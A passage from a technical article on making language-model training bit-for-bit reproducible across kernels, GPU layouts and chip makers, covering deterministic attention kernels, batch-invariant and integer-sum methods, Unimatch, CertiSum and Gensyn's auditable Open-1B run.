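Qiang and colleagues attribute much of this waiting to poor scheduling. If four processors all start with the first block of queries, they finish computing at about the same time and then queue to add to the same gradient. DASH instead starts each processor on a different block and rotates the blocks among them, so they always add to different gradients. Each gradient still receives its contributions in a fixed order.

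Language models need a more complicated schedule because they use causal attention, in which each token is compared only with itself and earlier tokens. Keys near the start of a text therefore take part in more comparisons than keys near the end. In FlashAttention-3's schedule, processors with less work sit idle. DASH provides two alternative schedules.

- Descending order starts with the last queries and works backwards. Processors with short tasks finish early and can begin the next attention head.
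- Symmetric shift pairs blocks with a lot of work with blocks that have little, so that all processors have about the same amount, and then rotates the queries.

The paper estimates the time each schedule takes. Let n be the number of processors, m the number of attention heads, c the time to compute one block's contribution and r the time to add it. The estimates for causal attention are:

- FlashAttention-3: m × n × (c + r) + (n − 1) × r
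- Descending order: m × (n + 1) × (c + r) / 2 + (n − 1) × r
- Symmetric shift: m × (n + 1) × (c + r) / 2

With n = 4, m = 2, c = 4 and r = 1, these come to 43, 28 and 25 units of time. The formulas predict a large gain, but they don't account for the time processors spend signalling to one another or for each processor's limited fast memory.

The measured gains were smaller, with a best result of 1.28 times the throughput of FlashAttention-3's deterministic backward pass. Qiang and colleagues tested on NVIDIA H800 GPUs with random 16-bit inputs and head dimensions of 64 and 128. They kept the total at 16,384 tokens and varied the sequence length from 512 to 16,384. Even if the best gain occurred where the original throughput loss was 37.9%, the pass would run at about 79% of the nondeterministic speed (0.621 × 1.28).

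For causal attention, symmetric shift was faster with the smaller heads. With the larger heads, its extra bookkeeping overflowed the processors' fastest memory, so the simpler descending order was faster. For attention without the causal restriction, DASH was slightly slower than FlashAttention-3 at the longest text length, where signalling among 128 blocks took more time than the better schedule saved.

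Attention is only part of a model, so the overall gain is smaller still. Qiang and colleagues timed the forward and backward passes of a complete transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model. For three language models at sequence lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, DASH was 2% to 10% faster than the deterministic baseline. The average speedup across all the models they tried, including image models, was about 5%, which they say matches their experience of training on thousands of GPUs.

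Achanta later obtained less favourable results for DASH on an H100 GPU with newer software. DASH was slightly slower than FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode on eight attention shapes from real models, and about 5% faster on settings like those in the DASH paper. Achanta was testing a competing kernel, but a developer should still time DASH on the intended model and chip before relying on the 1.28 figure.

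### Adding whole numbers instead

Achanta's FoldAttention avoids the waiting. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available digits. The kernel therefore rounds each contribution to a common grid, adds the results as integers, and converts the total back. On a grid with steps of 0.001, for example, contributions of 0.1234, 0.0567 and −0.0891 become 123, 57 and −89. These add up to 91 in any order, which converts back to a gradient of 0.091.

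The grid must be the same for every processor and fine enough to keep useful detail. Before adding anything, the kernel finds the largest entries in its inputs and uses them to calculate B, an upper limit on the combined size of the contributions. Finding a maximum does not depend on order either. The kernel then multiplies each contribution by a power of two:

scale = 2^(30 − ⌈log₂ B⌉)

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This scale ensures the total fits in a 32-bit integer. With C contributions, the rounding error is at most C × B / 2³⁰. For 128 contributions, this limit is about one ten-millionth of B.

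On the eight shapes, FoldAttention's backward pass was on average 1.23 times as fast as the best deterministic alternative and 1.05 times as fast as the best nondeterministic one. The deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 took 24% and 19% longer than their ordinary modes. For a language model with one billion parameters, the time for a full training step was within 0.5% of the time with nondeterministic kernels. Three training runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights and a validation loss of 3.946, which was within the range of the other kernels. Achanta used a single GPU, so these tests don't cover sums across chips. The kernel works only on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs and doesn't support some newer forms of attention.

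### From PaLM to current practice

Google could already restart the training of a 540-billion-parameter language model from any checkpoint and repeat the original steps bit for bit, as Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues describe in *PaLM* (2022). If the run had reached step 17,000 and the team restarted it from step 15,000, the 2,000 repeated steps were identical to the originals. This required deterministic operations in Google's JAX-based software and a data format in which the step number alone determined the batch.

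Google used replays to investigate sudden jumps in the loss, which occurred about 20 times. When the team trained on the same batches from an earlier checkpoint, the loss did not jump, so the batches alone had not caused the jumps.

Deterministic settings are now a standard feature of training software. PyTorch, Megatron and Primus have them, and NVIDIA's TAO toolkit has included them since version 7.0.1, according to NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, report that companies increasingly use deterministic training as standard practice. Models with new kinds of layers are harder to make deterministic, because ready-made switches may not exist for them or may disable too much. AMD's example scripts turn deterministic mode off for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks,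 because the scripts depend on fast kernels that the mode disables.

DeepSeek rewrote the kernels instead. *DeepSeek-V4* describes three changes to the backward pass:

- For attention, each processor adds its gradients into a separate area of memory, and a later step combines those areas in a fixed order.
- For the specialized subnetworks, the software decides the order of tokens in advance and gives each sending chip its own area on the receiving chip. Otherwise the chips compete for positions, and the order of the sums changes.
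- For a small matrix multiplication in the hyper-connections, the kernel saves each part of a divided sum, and another kernel adds the parts in a fixed order.

DeepSeek also made its kernels batch-invariant. It reports "minimal performance overhead" but gives no figure for training. AMD advises using deterministic mode for debugging and validation and turning it off for production runs. A developer who wants to check a production run by exact replay must leave it on, and so needs kernels like DeepSeek's that are fast enough to use throughout the run.

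## Making results independent of batch size and GPU layout

With the settings in the previous section, a replay matches the original run bit for bit only if it uses the same number of GPUs and divides the work among them the same way. A developer who trained on 1,024 GPUs therefore needs 1,024 GPUs to repeat even ten steps, and is unlikely to have a second, trusted cluster of that size. If the GPU layout did not affect the results, the developer could repeat the ten steps more slowly on a smaller trusted cluster and still expect an exact match.

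With ordinary software, the GPU layout affects the exact bits of the result. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on two GPUs and then on four, keeping everything else the same. Repeating the two-GPU run gave identical results, but the four-GPU run had a slightly different loss. Even before training, some of the model's next-token predictions changed with the number of GPUs. In MXFP4, a 4-bit number format that makes training cheaper, 18 times as many predictions changed as in BF16, a common 16-bit format.

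### Where the layout enters a sum

Engineers usually divide a large run in several ways at once, and most of these ways break up a long sum.

| Way of dividing the work | What each GPU handles | Sum that it breaks up |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and some of the examples | Each weight's gradient, which adds over all examples |
| Micro-batches | Its examples, a few at a time | The same gradient, into smaller parts |
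| Tensor parallelism | Part of each large weight matrix | Some matrix multiplications |
| Context parallelism | Part of each long text | Attention, which adds over many tokens |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the specialized subnetworks | The combined output of the subnetworks that a token used |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | None |

In every row but the last, changing the number of GPUs moves the boundaries between the partial sums, which changes the rounding. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs running the same model and traced most of the difference between their results to how the sums were divided. Changing a single setting, such as the degree of expert parallelism or the batch size, produced 95% to 99% of the usual difference.

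### How a kernel decides to split a sum

A kernel divides work among the cores of one GPU in much the same way, based on the shape of its input. Thinking Machines gives the example of multiplying a 1,024 × K matrix by a K × 1,024 matrix, where each entry of the result is a sum of K products. The kernel cuts the result into 64 tiles of 128 × 128 entries and gives each tile to one core. A large GPU has more than a hundred cores, so many would be idle.

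When there are too few tiles to keep every core busy, the kernel can split each sum of K products between two cores. One core adds the first K/2 products, the other adds the rest, and the kernel then adds the two partial sums. This method is called split-K. With 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns there are 256 tiles, enough for every core, so the kernel doesn't need to split the sums. The additions for the same row can therefore be grouped differently depending on how many other rows are processed with it.

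Split-KV is the equivalent for attention. A model that generates text one token at a time compares a single new query with the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. One query gives the cores little work to share, so the kernel divides the stored keys among them. If there are 1,000 keys, each core handles 250 when they are split into four parts and 500 when they are split into two. The best number of parts depends on how much other work the GPU has at that moment.

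Other kernel settings can also change the results, and the source code does not show which ones do. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *DETENT* that two tile widths in FlashAttention-3 gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to tokens). But 18 configurations of a kernel for the specialized subnetworks gave identical results. FlashAttention-3 has 18,472 configurations on an H100, and measuring each of them once would take a four-GPU machine about 4.8 days.

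A replay on fewer GPUs can change these splits and settings even though the developer has changed nothing in the software.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations in a model's forward pass that contain sums, so that the order of additions for one row no longer depends on how many other rows the kernel is processing.

- **Normalization.** This operation rescales each token's numbers by their typical size, which requires a sum of squares. The new kernel gives a whole row to one core. If there are fewer rows than cores, some cores stay idle, but such a small batch finishes quickly anyway.
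- **Matrix multiplication.** The new kernel uses one configuration for every input shape, without split-K. It also keeps to one of the chip's built-in matrix instructions, because different instructions may add in different orders internally. It is about 20% slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS library.
- **Attention.** With long texts and few queries, avoiding splits would be too slow. The kernel therefore fixes the size of each part and lets the number of parts vary. It always cuts 1,000 keys into parts of 256, 256, 256 and 232, however many cores are free.

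The attention kernel also has to treat stored and new keys as one continuous list. Suppose it works in blocks of 32 keys and has 80 stored keys and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the stored keys and two for the new ones, whereas all 128 keys together fit in four blocks with different boundaries.

To test the batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines gave a 235-billion-parameter model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times. The model generated the most probable token at each step, so every answer should have been the same. With ordinary kernels, it produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

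The batch-invariant kernels were also slower. On one GPU with an eight-billion-parameter model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, about 62% longer than with the ordinary kernels.

Developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, used these kernels to build a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with the two faster attention libraries, and a range of 24.4% to 46.0%. Thinking Machines tested a different workload, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

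The slowdown is much larger under heavier use on several GPUs. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per generated token as its normal mode. The equivalent mode in vLLM, another such program, took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The highest figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Xin and colleagues reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal by keeping the fast kernels and holding constant only the values that make the choice of kernel depend on the batch, such as the number of attention splits.

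None of these methods makes results independent of the number of GPUs. Thinking Machines did not cover sums across GPUs. LMSYS reports that SGLang's results are deterministic with tensor parallelism over one or two GPUs but not yet over more. Batch size can also still affect sums across GPUs. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the all-reduce for arrays of certain sizes can switch between two methods as the batch size changes.

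### What training adds

Batch-invariant kernels were first developed to give users of a running model consistent answers, and they do not cover every sum in training. In the forward pass, each token has its own row of results, and a batch-invariant kernel computes that row the same way regardless of the other rows in the batch. But the gradient of a weight sums contributions from every token in the batch, and computing rows independently does not fix the order in which the kernel adds those contributions.

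Suppose a batch has eight examples, which contribute gradients g₁ to g₈. Two GPUs with four examples each compute (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) + (g₅ + g₆ + g₇ + g₈). Four GPUs with two examples each first compute four sums of two gradients, then combine those. Batch-invariant kernels are enough for inference, where changing the number of model copies has the same effect as changing the batch size, but not for training, where the copies have to combine their gradients.

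The backward pass of attention has the same problem. It sums over the tokens of a text, so its result depends on how the text is split across GPUs, even with the deterministic attention kernels described earlier.

If only the number of model copies changes, the developer can preserve the original grouping. For example, the developer can replay a four-GPU run on two GPUs by having each GPU process two of the original slices in turn, keeping the four gradients separate, and then combining them in the original order. Rhyner and colleagues list an earlier system, EasyScale, that keeps results the same when the number of copies changes and has a reported overhead below 1%. EasyScale does not address tensor or context parallelism, which may also have to change on a smaller cluster.

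### Three ways to remove the dependence on layout

Three methods give the same sum on any number of GPUs: fixing one addition tree, splitting the work by outputs, and adding whole numbers. The table applies each to 1000 + 4 + 6 + 6 in a format that keeps three significant digits. The true total is 1016, which rounds to 1020 in this format. An arrow means rounding or converting.

| Method | One GPU | Two GPUs |
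|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 1000 + 4 → 1000, then + 6 → 1010, then + 6 → **1020** | 1000 + 4 → 1000 and 6 + 6 = 12, then 1000 + 12 → **1010** |
| One fixed tree | 1000 + 4 → 1000 and 6 + 6 = 12, then 1000 + 12 → **1010** | The same additions, one pair on each GPU: **1010** |
| Splitting by outputs | Adds from left to right: **1020** | One GPU does this whole sum from left to right and the other does a different sum: **1020** |
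| Integers, in steps of 2 | 500 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 508 → 1016 → **1020** | 502 + 6 = 508 → 1016 → **1020** |

The fixed tree gives the same answer everywhere, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate. Here its answer happens to be further from the true total than the single GPU's ordinary result.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to tensor parallelism with Tree-Based Invariant Kernels (TBIK), which combine the parts of a sum in one fixed tree. Suppose the kernel cuts a long sum into 64 parts. A single GPU combines them in pairs, leaving 32, then 16, and so on, until one remains after six rounds. With four GPUs, each GPU reduces 16 parts to one partial sum in four rounds, and the GPUs then combine their partial sums in two more. The pairs are the same in both cases. With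 T parts and C GPUs, there are log₂(T/C) rounds inside each GPU and log₂ C between them, so the total is log₂ T regardless of the number of GPUs.

Zhang and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter model in 12 setups, with one to eight GPUs and three batch sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, ordinary kernels gave a different answer in every setup. Batch-invariant kernels alone gave an average of 7.87 different answers per problem, and adding the trees reduced this to one. In a separate speed test on four GPUs, generating text took 22% to 63% longer with both methods. The batch-invariant kernels accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of that, and the trees for the rest.

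vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes kernels with a similar aim that also cover expert parallelism. They added 25% to the time of a 50-step reinforcement-learning run on eight H100 GPUs. Both projects set out to make a model's token probabilities agree between two programs, which is a weaker result than identical gradients.

Tensor parallelism can divide a weight matrix by columns or by rows. A column split gives each GPU some complete outputs, so the GPUs only have to copy results to one another. A row split gives each GPU a partial sum for every output, and an all-reduce has to add these sums. The usual design alternates the two, because the column split leaves its results where the row split needs them. Using only column splits removes the addition across GPUs but requires more communication, because each GPU then needs all the inputs. Some operations also have too few outputs to occupy every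 GPU.

Integers add up to the same total in any grouping, so one method is to round values to a fixed grid and add them as integers, as in the FoldAttention kernel described earlier. When the sum spans several GPUs, every GPU has to use the same grid and set it before it has the other GPUs' values. A grid that is too coarse loses detail, while one that is too fine can make the total overflow. Wider integers help with both problems but take more memory and network traffic.

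### Unimatch

Zhu and colleagues combined column splits and integer addition in Unimatch, a system for reinforcement learning that they published in November 2026. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another trains the model on them. Both compute the probability of every token from the same weights, but they divide the work differently because they do different jobs. Similarly, a shadow run on a smaller cluster repeats the original run's computation but has to divide the work differently.

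Before Unimatch, developers who wanted exact agreement made both programs add numbers in the same order. Each program then had to give up the layouts and run-time choices that conflicted with this order. The worst-affected system that Zhu and colleagues measured lost up to 91% of its training throughput. It could not use tensor, context or expert parallelism when generating answers, and its steps took 7.31 to 10.88 times as long as those of the unmodified programs. Few developers would accept this slowdown for a production run, although it might be tolerable for repeating a few steps.

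Unimatch treats each kind of division separately.

- For tensor parallelism, it uses column splits throughout. The GPUs send 2.00 to 2.30 times as much data, but a kernel sends each finished tile while it computes the next, so most of the extra time disappears.
- For attention, it cuts the text into blocks of 128 keys at fixed positions. It uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic inside a block and adds the blocks' results as 64-bit integers.
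- For expert parallelism, it converts each subnetwork's output to an integer before adding anything. It adds in 32 bits but normally sends only the low 16 bits over the network, with a separate carry in the rare cases where a sum does not fit.

Attention is the hardest of these because its terms contain exponentials that can become very large. For a query with scores x₁, x₂ and so on, and value vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, the output is

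o = Σ e^(xⱼ − c) vⱼ / Σ e^(xⱼ − c)

Mathematically, the output is the same for any c, because c cancels. Ordinary kernels set c to the largest score in each part of the text, so c depends on where the parts begin and end. Unimatch sets c to the largest score in the block that contains the query. GPUs can compute this score under any layout without using the rest of the text, and it is usually close to the overall maximum.

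Zhu and colleagues tested Unimatch on two mixture-of-experts models with about 30 billion parameters, using 64 NVIDIA H20 GPUs. Over 300 training steps and 16.6 billion generated tokens, the two programs computed the same log-probability for every token, bit for bit, despite using different layouts. The unmodified programs disagreed on 88.2% of tokens. A Unimatch step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as an ordinary one, depending on the model and the length of the answers. In one long step, the training program needed 1.21 to 1.34 times as much memory.

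Exact agreement may also have helped the training itself. With the unmodified programs, the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300, but it reached 36.7% with Unimatch. Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once.

#### One rounding unit

Another of their experiments shows why a tolerance is a poor substitute for exact agreement. Zhu and colleagues took two identical Unimatch runs and, in one of them, changed one element of one token's input to the first layer by a single rounding unit, roughly the smallest change the number format allows. On later tokens, the difference between the two runs was 69% to 91% of the normal difference between the unmodified programs. Attention carries the change to every later token, and the change can also send a token to a different specialized subnetwork.

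A developer checking a run can therefore tell very little about the size of a mismatch's cause from the size of the mismatch in the model's output. A harmless rounding difference and a small deliberate change can produce equally large mismatches a few hundred tokens later. For the same reason, removing most of the layout's effects is not enough. When Zhu and colleagues restored the ordinary version of one reduction in Unimatch, such as the all-reduce for tensor parallelism, 93% to 98% of the usual difference came back.

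#### What the guarantee covers

Unimatch's guarantee covers log-probabilities from the forward pass but not every gradient. Unimatch adds the gradients that flow back through the subnetworks as integers, so they don't depend on the degree of tensor parallelism or on where each subnetwork is placed. But it keeps the ordinary backward kernel for attention, so attention gradients still change with context parallelism. The guarantee also doesn't cover the sum of weight gradients across copies of the model.

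With Unimatch, a developer could load a checkpoint on a smaller cluster, run the forward pass on the original batch, and expect exactly the log-probabilities that the main run recorded. A mismatch would point to a fault or an alteration in the forward pass. But this check would miss the altered kernel in the earlier example, which multiplied one layer's gradient by 1.001, because a forward pass from the next checkpoint would start from the altered weights and reproduce the run's own log-probabilities. To find the alteration, the developer has to recompute the gradient or the weight update, and even with Unimatch, a different GPU layout could change the bits of either result.

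### Extending the guarantee to gradients and weights

Rhyner and colleagues built CertiSum, which covers the whole training step. They tested it by training an eight-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X GPUs with different data, tensor and context parallelism. The losses, gradients, weights and optimizer state stayed identical across layouts.

It uses the low precision of MXFP4 numbers. Each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, times a power-of-two scale that it shares with 31 neighbours. In units of half the scale, every number is a whole number between −12 and 12, so the product of two of them is at most 144.

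The GPU adds these products in the 32-bit floating-point format, which represents every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, without rounding. If all the scales in each row are equal, 4,096 products add up to at most 4,096 × 144 = 589,824, so no addition rounds and the order doesn't affect the result. But if most blocks in both rows have scales 16 times as large as the smallest one, the sum can be up to 256 times as large, about 151 million, and additions can round.

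CertiSum therefore computes an upper limit for each output from statistics it collects while converting numbers to MXFP4. If the limit is low enough, CertiSum keeps the GPU's fast result. Otherwise, it recomputes the output exactly. In the tests, 99.2% of matrix outputs needed no more than the 24 bits available. The groups of 32 numbers must also stay the same in every layout, because a number's rounding depends on the scale of its group.

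The check seldom succeeds for attention and for most weight gradients, so CertiSum uses slower exact kernels for them from the start. These operations account for 46% to 68% of the arithmetic in matrix multiplications. A training step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than in ordinary MXFP4 training with large inputs, and 15.4% to 77.3% longer with small ones. Rhyner and colleagues list a reported overhead of 2% for deterministic training in NVIDIA's Megatron Core, but that method repeats a run only in the same layout. As with the deterministic settings, the original run has to use the layout-independent arithmetic too.

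CertiSum works only with MXFP4. For BF16 and 32-bit numbers, phanerozoic's *det-train* provides a small open-source library that adds products into integers wide enough for the format's full range. A matrix multiplication split across four GPUs gave the same bits as one on a single GPU. The library also covers the backward pass of these multiplications, but it has no attention kernel. It can't use the GPU's fast matrix hardware, so phanerozoic recommends it for debugging and audits, where a developer can accept slow arithmetic for a few steps.

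### DeepSeek-V4's production kernels

DeepSeek used batch-invariant kernels, along with the deterministic backward pass described earlier, for models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the aim was to make training reproducible and to achieve bit-for-bit agreement between pre-training, post-training and inference.

For attention, DeepSeek replaced ordinary split-KV with two kernels. The first computes the attention for a whole text on a single core, which is efficient when there are enough texts to occupy every core. At the end of a batch only a few texts may remain, so the second kernel spreads each of them over several cores. DeepSeek designed the second kernel to add numbers in the same order as the first, so the results are the same whichever kernel handles a text.

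DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix multiplication library, DeepGEMM, and stopped using split-K in most cases, but kept it for the small multiplication in the hyper-connections described earlier.

DeepSeek also changed how GPUs combine the gradients of the specialized subnetworks. The GPUs first exchange their gradients, and each GPU then adds the ones it receives in 32-bit precision. This replaces adding along a ring or tree and is meant to keep rounding errors from building up. The change alone does not make the result independent of the layout, because with a different number of GPUs each incoming gradient would cover a different set of examples. *DeepSeek-V4* claims batch invariance and determinism, but neither implies that a replay on fewer GPUs would end with the same weights.

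DeepSeek describes the overhead of batch-invariant attention during text generation as "negligible" and reports that its matrix multiplication equals or beats ordinary split-K "in most major scenarios". It gives no timings for either claim, doesn't identify the scenarios in which its multiplication is slower, and doesn't separate the overhead of batch invariance from that of the deterministic backward pass. The kernels were fast enough for DeepSeek to train very large models, but another developer would need to time them on the intended model and GPUs before budgeting for a run.

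## Reproducing the same bits on different hardware

Replaying training on another maker's chips can expose tampering that a replay on the original stack would repeat, but the result is clear only if the two kinds of chip can produce the same bits. Two chips can add the same numbers in the same order and still round the results differently, so fixing the order of addition does not guarantee matching bits.

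Developers can get the same bits from different chips in two ways. They can restrict the original run to arithmetic that every chip performs identically, which slows that run. Or they can do the original run at full speed with its chip's own arithmetic and emulate that arithmetic on a different chip afterwards, which makes the replay slow.

### Why chips disagree

Donaghy and colleagues, who trained the auditable model Open-1B, describe five differences in ordinary arithmetic. The examples below use the three-digit format from earlier.

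- Chips group long sums differently, which changes the rounding.
- Some chips compute a × b + c in one fused instruction that rounds once, and others multiply, round, add and round again. With a = 1.23, b = 4.56 and c = −5.61, the exact product is 5.6088. Separate instructions round it to 5.61 and give 0, but a fused instruction gives −0.0012. The compiler usually decides which to use.
- Subnormal numbers lie between zero and the smallest number that a format can store at full precision, about 10⁻³⁸ for 32 bits. Processors and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default, but Apple GPUs replace them with zero.
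- A processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU have different random-number generators, so one seed gives three different sequences. Two runs would then start from different weights.
- Processors divide, but NVIDIA's software turns division by a fixed number into multiplication by its reciprocal. Dividing 8 by 6 gives 1.33. The reciprocal of 6 rounds to 0.167, and 8 × 0.167 = 1.336, which rounds to 1.34.

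Exponentials are another source of differences between chips, because the floating-point standard does not fix their last digits. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that NVIDIA's special circuits for exponentials and similar functions always give the same output for the same input. But that output can be off by two units in the last binary place from the correctly rounded result, and the circuits use lookup tables that vary between chip designs.

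### Rounding inside the matrix units

Most of the arithmetic in training runs on matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores and AMD calls Matrix Cores. One instruction multiplies two small blocks of numbers and adds the products to a running total. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) points out that these units do not follow the floating-point standard and that their results change from one GPU generation to the next. Software can't correct this, because the circuit fixes the order of additions inside an instruction.

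GPU makers do not document exactly how their matrix units do arithmetic. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked this out for ten GPU architectures in *MMA-Sim* by feeding the units carefully chosen inputs. For most 16-bit formats, an NVIDIA unit computes each product exactly and lines the products up with the largest term. It then cuts off the binary digits beyond a certain place, adds what is left exactly, and cuts the total to fit the output.

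The table gives their models' results for 1 − 1 + 2⁻²⁵, with the terms in that order. The correct answer is 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003.

| GPU | How the unit adds products of 16-bit numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | Keeps 23 binary places | 0 |
| NVIDIA A100 | Keeps 24 binary places | 0 |
| NVIDIA H100 and B200 | Keep 25 binary places | 2⁻²⁵ |
| AMD MI250X | Adds in pairs with ordinary 32-bit additions | 2⁻²⁵ |
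| AMD MI300X | Keeps 24 binary places | 0 |

The MI300X also rounds down when it adds the products to the running total. Xie and colleagues give the example of 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001, where the last term is the running total. NVIDIA's units return 0, but the MI300X returns −0.25.

The differences are larger for 8-bit floating-point numbers. The H100 keeps only 13 binary places for them, while the newer B200 keeps 25. In each step of a sum, the H100 can therefore lose any term smaller than about one eight-thousandth of the largest. A developer who replayed an honest 8-bit H100 run on a B200 would need a tolerance wide enough for those losses, and a small alteration could go undetected within it.

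### Open-1B

Gensyn, a company that is building a market for computing power, released the 1.61-billion-parameter model Open-1B in September 2026. It trained the model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs in six machines, over 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of active training. All of the model's arithmetic goes through RepOps, a library of operations that give the same bits on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. Gensyn first built the library for *Verde*, its protocol for checking machine-learning work by untrusted suppliers, whose hardware ranges from data centres to MacBooks.

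RepOps makes every chip behave like the least capable one. Apple GPUs discard subnormal numbers, so RepOps discards them everywhere. It adds numbers in one fixed order and never fuses a multiplication with an addition. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so any chip can compute the 500th without generating the first 499. To compute averages, every machine multiplies by the same precomputed reciprocal.

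The model's main layers use 8-bit integers, which avoids the undocumented rounding in the matrix units. The product of two such integers is at most 128 × 128 = 16,384. Even a sum of 16,384 products, one for each token that a GPU handles at a time, is at most about 268 million, which is well below the 32-bit integer limit of about 2.1 billion. The sum is therefore exact in any order. The attention backward pass adds its query gradients as 64-bit integers so that their order doesn't affect the result either.

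#### The data stream

A replay also has to read the same text in the same order. Ordinary data loaders often change the order when the number of GPUs changes, so Gensyn defined the training data as a single numbered sequence of windows, each 4,097 tokens long. Three random number generators determine the sequence. One picks the source of the next document, one shuffles the files within each source, and one shuffles the documents within each file. Their seeds come from the run's seed and facts about the dataset, such as source names. Gensyn computes a standard hash of each name because Python's built-in hash gives a different value each time the program starts.

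The software divides the windows among the GPUs only after this. With R GPUs, window n goes to GPU n mod R. Window 30 would go to GPU 30 in a run on 48 GPUs and to GPU 6 in a run on eight, but it would contain the same text in both.

#### Ordered sums and fingerprints

Even with the same data stream, GPUs can combine their gradients in a different order, because the order NVIDIA's communication library uses depends on the network layout. Donaghy and colleagues found that adding the same gradients on one device gave a result within about one part in 10¹¹ of the library's, but not bitwise identical.

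Gensyn replaced the library's method. Within a machine, the GPUs first exchange pieces of their gradients without summing them, and each GPU then adds the pieces it receives in a fixed order. The machines then combine their gradients in a fixed tree.

At every step, the software also computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each GPU's data, weights, optimizer state and gradients. Gensyn publishes these hashes for every step and a full checkpoint for every hundredth step.

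### Replaying a cluster's step on one device

The audit program that Gensyn released with the model can repeat the work of all 48 GPUs on a single device. For most of the run, each GPU handled six micro-batches per step, with four texts in each.

1. Load the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the data stream.
2. Compute the gradients for the first GPU's six micro-batches one after another, and add up one sixth of each.
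3. Do the same for the other seven GPUs in that machine. Add each result to a running total in order, then take one eighth.
4. Repeat this for the other five machines, and combine the six results as ((m₁ + m₂) + (m₃ + m₄)) + (m₅ + m₆).
5. Take one sixth of the total, update the weights, and compare the hashes with the published ones.

The device has to hold only two gradients in memory during an addition, rather than all 48 or even six. A full gradient in 32-bit numbers takes about 6.4 gigabytes, so the program adds m₁ and m₂ as soon as both are ready, keeps only their sum, and moves any total it isn't using to disk.

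An auditor can start only from a saved checkpoint, because a hash can confirm the model's state but cannot restore it. To check step 12,345, for example, the auditor has to load the checkpoint from step 12,300 and replay 45 steps. The most an auditor would have to replay is 100 steps. Eight H100s ran Gensyn's software at 42,100 tokens a second, which suggests that a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step of 4.7 million tokens. Replaying 45 steps would then take about 11 hours, and 100 steps about 25 hours. The auditor can find the first bad step in the segment by comparing hashes after every step.

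The run stopped and restarted six times, each time from an earlier checkpoint. Gensyn checked each restart on the original hardware by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps. Donaghy and colleagues do not report an audit by outsiders on other hardware.

### The price of common arithmetic

Gensyn compared its software with an ordinary PyTorch version of the same model. The table gives thousands of tokens per second, without hashing.

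| Machines (eight H100s each) | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | PyTorch compared with 8-bit RepOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 6.8 times as fast |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 5.2 times |

The gap narrows with more machines largely because PyTorch loses more of its speed to Gensyn's slow network, and RepOps's own overhead does not shrink. The last column also understates how much reproducibility slows training, because 8-bit arithmetic offsets part of the slowdown. With 16-bit numbers on both sides, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast on one machine and 8.8 times as fast on six.

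Hashing added about 6 seconds to every step, or 21% of the step time on six machines. With hashing included, PyTorch was about 6.7 times as fast as the software Gensyn used for the real run. At PyTorch's speed, the 400 billion tokens would have taken about four days. Hashing could become much faster, because Gensyn copies the data from the GPUs to the host processor to hash it and plans to hash it on the GPUs instead.

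The ordered sums between machines add less time than the slow kernels, although this depends on the number of machines. In an isolated test, adding in a fixed tree of pairs took 13% longer than NVIDIA's method on two machines but 3.5 times as long on six, because the tree needs extra messages when the number of machines is not a power of two.

The model is also somewhat worse. After 400 billion tokens, its loss was about 0.2 nats higher than the PyTorch version's, so it gave the correct next token a probability about 18% lower on average. The two versions differ in both number format and software, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap. Rounding to 8 bits, which Gensyn chose to offset the slowdown, is a likely cause.

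### What a matching replay proves

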